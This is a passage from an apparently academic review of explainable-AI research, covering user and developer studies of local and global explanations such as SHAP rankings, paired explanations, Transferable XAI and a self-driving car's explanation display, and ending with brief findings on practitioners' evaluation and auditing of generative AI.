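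Thirty researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic of their choice. Fifteen tried the local and global versions in random order, and the other fifteen had both explanations together. Those with both felt more able to explain how the system should change than people with either one alone. There was no significant difference in whether people felt the explanations helped them anticipate future recommendations, which was the question closest to forward simulation. None of the differences was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

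Radensky and colleagues then ran a controlled study with 30 researchers. From the two studies, they conclude that local and global explanations together are best for explaining how to improve recommendations. The global explanation alone appeared to work better than both for quickly spotting papers the system had wrongly included or missed.

The local explanations were at a disadvantage because the designers had added some randomness to the terms. They did this because accurate explanations of similar papers tend to repeat the same few terms, which leaves users little to adjust. People who also had the global list wanted less of this variety. Nine of the 30 participants in the first study said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one mentioned not using the global one. Radensky and colleagues think the page design may partly explain this.

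### Making decisions with a model's help

People can make good decisions with a model's help without understanding it. For example, a lender who copies every recommendation from an accurate model will make good decisions. A lender who understands a model may sensibly ignore it if it is poor.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. Each person saw an AI's recommendation, its stated confidence and one type of explanation. Some saw local attributions, and others saw what Cau and Spano call model-centric explanations.

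The first analysis covered 1,066 decisions in which the AI was right. Local attributions raised the odds of a correct decision by 46%, while high stated confidence nearly tripled them. But when the AI is right, a correct decision is one that agrees with it, so an explanation that merely made people more compliant would look just as helpful.

Cases where the AI was wrong can show whether people were merely complying. Cau and Spano analysed 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. They divided people by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Local attributions reduced copying of the AI's mistake from 28% to 11% among people who scored low, but copying rose from 17% to 24% among those who scored high.

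This reversal is only just significant (p = 0.041), and its size is uncertain. The paper's regression table implies much higher rates of copying for the hiring task than the reported ones, with a fall from 81% to 62% in the first group and a rise from 67% to 80% in the second. Both sets of figures show the same reversal, but they are hard to reconcile.

The experiments also varied things other than scope. In the loan task, the model-centric explanations were anchors, which are local rules, so the task compared two kinds of local explanation. The result may reflect a preference for coloured bars over rules.

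### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from their different tasks. Local explanations looked best when people judged one case with its explanation in front of them, as in the zebra and loan experiments. With a global explanation, the reader has to work out how all the features of a particular case combine. Adjusting a feed requires people to think about the system as a whole. In that task, having both kinds of explanation seemed to help most, and more people neglected the local explanations than the global one.

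"Global" also meant something different in each experiment: averages over pictures of one class, a complete list of rules, or the weights of a linear model. Even when all the explanations are global, people's performance depends on the task. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) showed 340 people global explanations as rules, weights or a mixture of the two. They were worse at finding a change that would alter the prediction than at predicting the output, because finding such a change required them to reason backwards from the result.

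Another possible reason is that some users can check the evidence themselves. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), global explanations helped people predict outcomes that had an unclear relation to the data, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. When people could read a text and form their own opinion, global explanations added work without improving performance. This is plausible, but the survey cites only two studies for each finding.

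The survey also argues that online workers with no stake in a task put in less effort than people doing their own jobs. This could matter here because the zebra and recommender studies recruited people with relevant expertise, while the heart-disease and loan studies recruited online workers. Expertise may also change which explanations people want. Radensky and colleagues cite a study in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones.

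### Stating how far an explanation applies

A disclaimer is a simple way to discourage people from applying local explanations too widely. In an experiment, Xuan and colleagues found that people drew conclusions that went beyond the accurate explanations they were given. Several of the same researchers then considered what designers could do about this in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025). They give the example of a doctor who reads why a model predicted diabetes for one patient. A disclaimer could say that the explanation applies only to this patient, and that glucose may not be the most important factor for others.

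They think that stating what an explanation leaves out and warning against wrong conclusions helps but is not enough. An explanation leaves out too much for anyone to list it all, and readers warned against one conclusion may still not know the right one. They propose pairing explanations so that each corrects a likely misreading of the other. Suppose an attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would reduce the risk enough. A counterfactual might show that the smallest sufficient change is to lower blood pressure and exercise more. On its own, the counterfactual could suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, which the attribution corrects.

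For an explanation X and a possible partner Y, they define the information gained as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that Y shares with X. A good partner adds a lot of information but shares enough with X for people to connect the two. Xuan and colleagues suggest estimating H from such things as the number of features and the length of the explanation, but they do not calculate it for any pair.

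They have not tested the proposal on people, and they leave for future work whether pairs of explanations prevent more mistakes than disclaimers do. Their main example would also do little for global understanding, because both explanations concern the same patient. They advise against pairing a counterfactual with a global ranking of features because they think people would struggle to connect the two.

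Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap* (2021), tried to link local and global explanations more directly. His interface, SHAPRap, shows SHAP values for individual loan applicants next to box plots of each feature's SHAP values across the dataset. Short texts explain each element when the user points at it. If an applicant's SHAP value lies far outside the usual range, the interface shows an orange warning not to generalise from it.

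The warning appears when a value lies beyond the edge of the box by more than 1.5 times the box's width, so it catches rare exceptions but misses common interactions. In the model x1·x2, the SHAP value of x1 when x1 = 1 is +1/2 for half of inputs and −1/2 for the other half. The box stretches from −1/2 to +1/2, so no value triggers a warning, even though the sign of each value depends on x2. A careful user could still notice that the box is wide, which Chromik intends as a sign of inconsistent behaviour.

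Sixteen people explored SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes and then predicted the model's output for six applicants, with the global view still available. Six of them did worse than the average for random guessing. Another six predicted well and rated their understanding as at least moderate. Several found the texts helpful, but some felt overwhelmed by the interactions. There was no control group, so the test cannot show whether linking the views improved understanding.

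*GLARE* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, that global explanations are often too large to read. It combines sufficient reasons for individual predictions into one large set of rules, stores the rules in a database and lets people ask about them in ordinary language. The design is based on the view that users rarely need a summary of the whole model. This suits people who know what to ask, but someone who does not suspect that a model relies on a hospital's tag may never ask about tags.

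### Explaining how the rules change

People could also learn one explanation and then learn how it changes elsewhere. An earlier method, Incremental XAI, does this for regions of a single model. In one example, a model adds $63,000 to a house's price for every extra 1,000 square feet, but $240,000 if the house is larger than 2,500 square feet. Someone who applied the first figure to a large house would underestimate the effect of an extra 1,000 square feet by $177,000. With Incremental XAI, people learn the weights for ordinary houses and then the few that differ for large ones.

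Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, extend the idea to related prediction tasks and to models with different features. If w is the list of weights in the original explanation, the new list is

w_new = A·w + b.

For another region of the same model, A leaves the weights unchanged and b adds the differences. For another task, b is zero and A multiplies each weight by a separate factor. To get from diabetes to heart disease, for instance, a user might learn that the weight for body mass index stays about the same, the weight for age becomes 1.6 times larger, and the weight for blood sugar becomes about five times smaller and changes sign. The method favours transformations that change few weights, so people have less to remember.

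Interviews with 16 students showed why this might help. Students who had an explanation for only one disease tended to apply its weights to both. Those who had a separate explanation for each disease found it hard to remember two lists.

Wang and colleagues then tested 400 people on two related tasks and 222 on models with different features. Participants predicted outputs with the weights hidden and again with them visible, and later tried to recall the weights. Overall, people given linked explanations predicted more accurately and better understood how the weights differed. But when the health models used different features, linked explanations were no better than separate ones for predicting the second model's output. Some people also found the display overwhelming.

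These are the strongest tests of any design in this group, with large samples and proper control groups. However, they measured accuracy against the simple linear model used as the explanation, whose predictions could differ from the AI's. Participants also earned bonuses for accuracy and typically spent over an hour on the study, and Wang and colleagues expect less motivated users to struggle more. Neither experiment covered regions of a single model, the case closest to moving from local to global understanding, because earlier work on Incremental XAI had already done so.

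### Correcting a driver's idea of a self-driving car

Most of these experiments took place on a screen, but *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in a real car, on closed courses and with an experienced safety driver. The car's planner scores 146 possible paths and takes the one most like human driving. The paper's method, CW-Net, replaces the planner's last layer with one that estimates how well the scene and path match named situations, such as "close to another vehicle". It then computes the score from these estimates alone and shows the estimates to the driver on a display.

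On three occasions, the display led the driver to revise a mistaken idea.

- The car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area, which the driver took to be the cause. The display indicated that parked vehicles were too close. When the driver moved the car away from them, it drove on.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, but the display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped.
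- The car stopped safely for a cyclist, but the estimate for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and started the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner had ignored the cyclist and that a backup system had stopped the car.

In each case, explanations of single moments corrected a belief about how the car behaves in general. But the display only suggested the new idea, and confirming it took a further test or analysis. Confirmation mattered because the estimates were often wrong, with an average accuracy of 54% on held-out data. The explanation about parked vehicles also came from a variant of CW-Net that did not use its estimates to choose the path.

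Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. One group saw the explanations, and a control group read only that the car had learned from human drivers. Everyone rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken idea. The average was 3.37 with explanations and 5.46 without, and the difference was significant for each event. The study did not compare local with global explanations, and nobody had to predict what the car would do next.

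Kenny and colleagues measured whether people rejected a wrong idea, but chose not to ask whether they agreed with the corrected one, because the explanation practically states it. They also dropped a fourth event from the results. In that event the display had again indicated a stopped vehicle, but later analysis showed that the car had braked because of a fault in the component that generates possible paths. People who saw this explanation also agreed significantly less with the driver's idea, even though the explanation gave the wrong cause. The online ratings therefore show that the explanations were persuasive, while the evidence that they were correct comes from the road tests and the later analysis.

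## Interviews and observation of developers who use these tools

Most of the people in these experiments spent a short time with a model that someone else had built. Developers are in a better position to use local explanations to understand the whole model, because they know the data, can query the model as often as they like and may work on it for months.

### Data scientists and planted problems

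Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) began *Interpreting Interpretability* by asking six data scientists at a large technology company which problems often came up in their work. They built these problems into a task based on US census data from 1994, with models that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Then they watched 11 data scientists explore the data and a model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used an additive model, whose charts show the actual function it applies to each feature. Both tools explained single predictions, drew a chart for each feature and ranked the features overall.

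Participants answered a question about each problem. Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests.

| Problem | What participants met | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | the average age, 38, in place of the real age for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | a question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
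| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate types of job | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | education recorded in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | weekly hours in bands of 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | a request to improve the model using local explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Most participants therefore recognised that 20 explained errors were not enough to show how to improve a model, at least when asked about it. They did much worse with the false ages. The model had learned that people aged 38 were unusually likely to earn a lot, and the charts correctly showed a spike there, but some participants explained it away. One saw the spike, did not know the reason and still concluded that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on age, found that the result agreed with SHAP and reported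 the highest possible confidence.

On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Every participant had a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools made people more or less likely to notice the problems.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. About half saw scrambled explanations, in which the features that contributed least appeared as the most important and vice versa. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to voice suspicions, and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready to deploy. People with more experience of machine learning tended to give lower ratings.

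Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis for explanations of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the overall ranking. About half did not understand the axes at all. These figures may understate what people got from the charts, because someone can see which feature ranks first without being able to define the score. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's.

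Watching people work also revealed reasons for trust that a prediction test would miss. One participant did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. Another thought that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

### Ten developers who all used the average

Kaur and colleagues recommended tools that make people think more slowly. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) tried one way of doing this in *Summarize with Caution*. They first interviewed ten developers in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. All ten ranked features by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work, although the researchers had not planned to ask about it. The developers used the ranking to get an overall picture of a model, check it against their expectations, choose which features to study more closely and describe the model to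 colleagues.

Some developers knew that ranking features by averages was risky. One called the ranking "somewhat arbitrary" but thought it could show whether a model relied on reasonable features. Others said it underrated features with rare but strong effects. Warning developers about averages may therefore change little, because they use them to save time. A model can have hundreds of features, and few developers would want to read a separate chart for each.

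Okeson and colleagues recruited the ten developers through their own institution, through personal contacts, and from people who had blogged about SHAP or a similar tool or contributed to its code. If the ten had been a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 74% of similar developers also use the average. Because they were not, the interviews are good evidence that some experienced users rely on the average, and of why they do, but weak evidence of how common the practice is.

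### What other rankings revealed

Okeson and colleagues compared four ways of summarising a feature's SHAP values over the training data.

| Statistic | Calculation | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | average size of the attributions | a large effect on average |
| Range | highest attribution minus lowest | a strong effect on at least one input |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | a strong effect on a sizeable group |
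| Frequency in the top three | share of inputs where the feature has one of the three largest attributions | a leading role in many predictions |

They applied these to an income model trained on the census data and a model of the risk of death trained on NHANES, a US health survey. Age had the highest average in both models.

In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by average attribution but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. A developer who looked only at the average might never have checked whether those losses were errors. The average can also mislead about how many people a feature matters for. Capital gain ranked third by average attribution but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours were in the top three for 34%, although their average attribution was much lower (0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gain).

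In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore had strong effects on more people, while a few unusual cases may account for the red cell count's range.

These rankings reveal rare effects and outliers but can still miss interactions. For example, all four statistics are the same for the models x1·x2 and (x1 + x2)/2, because each feature's SHAP values are +1/2 and −1/2 equally often in both.

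### Seven developers with four rankings

Seven of the ten developers agreed to a second interview of about an hour. Each looked at one of the two models, first with the usual ranking and then with all four rankings. They could look at charts of the individual SHAP values throughout. Okeson and colleagues asked each developer what the model had learned, how they would explain this to a non-specialist, and what they would do next to debug the model.

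When developers saw only one ranking of the features, most described the model in terms of the top few, usually three to five. They began to doubt these descriptions after seeing four rankings. One said that the new rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" on the importance of each feature. The detailed charts already contained much of the same information but had not made people cautious.

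Three developers looked for features that ranked highly on every list, and one of them became more confident that age mattered. Five looked for disagreements between the lists to investigate. One worked out that outliers had probably pushed capital gain up the ranking by average. Another followed up a high ranking for diastolic blood pressure and found patients with values below 20, which were probably missing values or typing errors.

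The developers' main complaint was about time. One said that people in industry are often in a hurry and could easily skip the extra rankings. Prediction tests cannot reveal this obstacle, because paid participants have no other work competing for their time. But the developers were seeing the rankings for the first time, and might use them faster with practice.

### Whether less certainty means more understanding

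Okeson and colleagues had hoped to reduce the developers' confidence, and in some cases this was clearly beneficial. For example, capital gain is not a leading influence on most predictions, so anyone who thinks it is would be better off doubting that belief. Doubt also led people to examine the data, where they found probable errors.

But one developer was confused, saying that the four charts seemed equivalent and that it was unclear which to trust. The charts measure different things, so there is no need to choose one over the others. This developer had lost confidence in a simple answer without gaining a better one. The developers did not have to predict the model's outputs before and after seeing the extra rankings, so the study cannot show whether their understanding improved overall. They also all saw the single ranking first, and being asked the same questions twice may itself make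 people doubt their first answers.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine lay people and found that further explanations did not reliably correct a misreading of the first one.

In a larger experiment, practitioners without an interpretability tool were less confident than those with one but gave more correct answers. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the census data and a model. One group had no tool. Each of the other four had either charts or an interactive tool, based on either an additive model or SHAP. The group without a tool got 59% of the answers right, compared with 41–44% for the others. Guessing would have scored 40%, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct.

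This does not show that doubt caused the better answers. The group without a tool spent about 20 minutes on the questions, while the others averaged between three and five minutes. Its members more often wrote their own code, and they used about twice as many hints as the people with static charts. At least one hint contained a local explanation, so the group was not entirely without them. In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). Doubt probably helps when it makes a developer check something, which developers in a hurry may not do.

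### How experts and novices use single cases

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a model that predicted survival on the Titanic. The novices moved quickly from the data to the SHAP charts, studied individual predictions and built a story about the model from them. The experts started with hypotheses about the data, looked at one representative chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. They often wrote their own code to check an idea.

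Working from the bottom up can reinforce a mistake. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and thought the explanation for one passenger agreed with this. Another concluded from the charts that women were more likely to survive, as they were in the actual disaster. A single case that seems to fit a general belief is poor evidence for it, especially if the belief comes from a misremembered chart.

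The experts made different mistakes from the novices. Several blamed SHAP for problems with the data or the model, and only two told these apart. On ten questions about the explanations, the novices scored 81% and the experts 74%. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, and the questions tested close reading of the charts more than the ability to predict the model's behavior. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

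In Naqvi and colleagues' first round of recruitment, hundreds of people scored highly on a test of AI knowledge. When the researchers spoke to them, most turned out to know much less than their scores implied and to be using generative AI during the study, a problem that an online survey might have missed. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through more trusted channels. Even genuine practitioners may lack the relevant experience. *ExCritique* (2026) interviewed nine practitioners about judging AI-generated explanations. Three had never had to do so directly and drew on similar work, such as judging translations.

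### From single outputs to claims about a whole system

Developers do not always build global explanations from local ones. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), participants had to design explanations of an image classifier for its users. For individual predictions, 98% highlighted parts of the image, mostly using anchors, LIME or SHAP. For the global explanation, most described the training data and reported the model's accuracy. This information helps people decide how much to rely on a model, but it does not explain how the model reaches its predictions.

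Teams that build products on language models have even fewer ways to study the model. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom used another company's model through an online interface. Such an interface does not normally give access to the model's internals, which tracing circuits requires. The practitioners' methods included "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and formed an impression of it. They could collect examples of failures but often could not tell whether the prompt, the system that retrieves documents or the model had caused them.

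Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and want to make them more systematic rather than replace them. Reading outputs can reveal problems that no existing metric covers, but it easily misses rare failures, as does reading heat maps one at a time. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000, a sample of 100 answers will probably contain none, although 300,000 questions would produce about 300.

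Auditors are more likely to find failures when they search for them deliberately. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to make a generative AI system misbehave, with and without help from AI agents. The agents raised the average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2% and led individual auditors to try a wider range of attacks. Because the success rate depends on how people search as well as on the system, it does not indicate how often the system fails in ordinary use.

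In a second study, the practitioners who would have to act on such audits wanted to know not just what had failed but also how the auditors had produced the findings, whether the successful attacks still worked after a fix, and how much the audit had covered. A developer cannot tell from a list of failures alone which kinds of request the auditors never tried.
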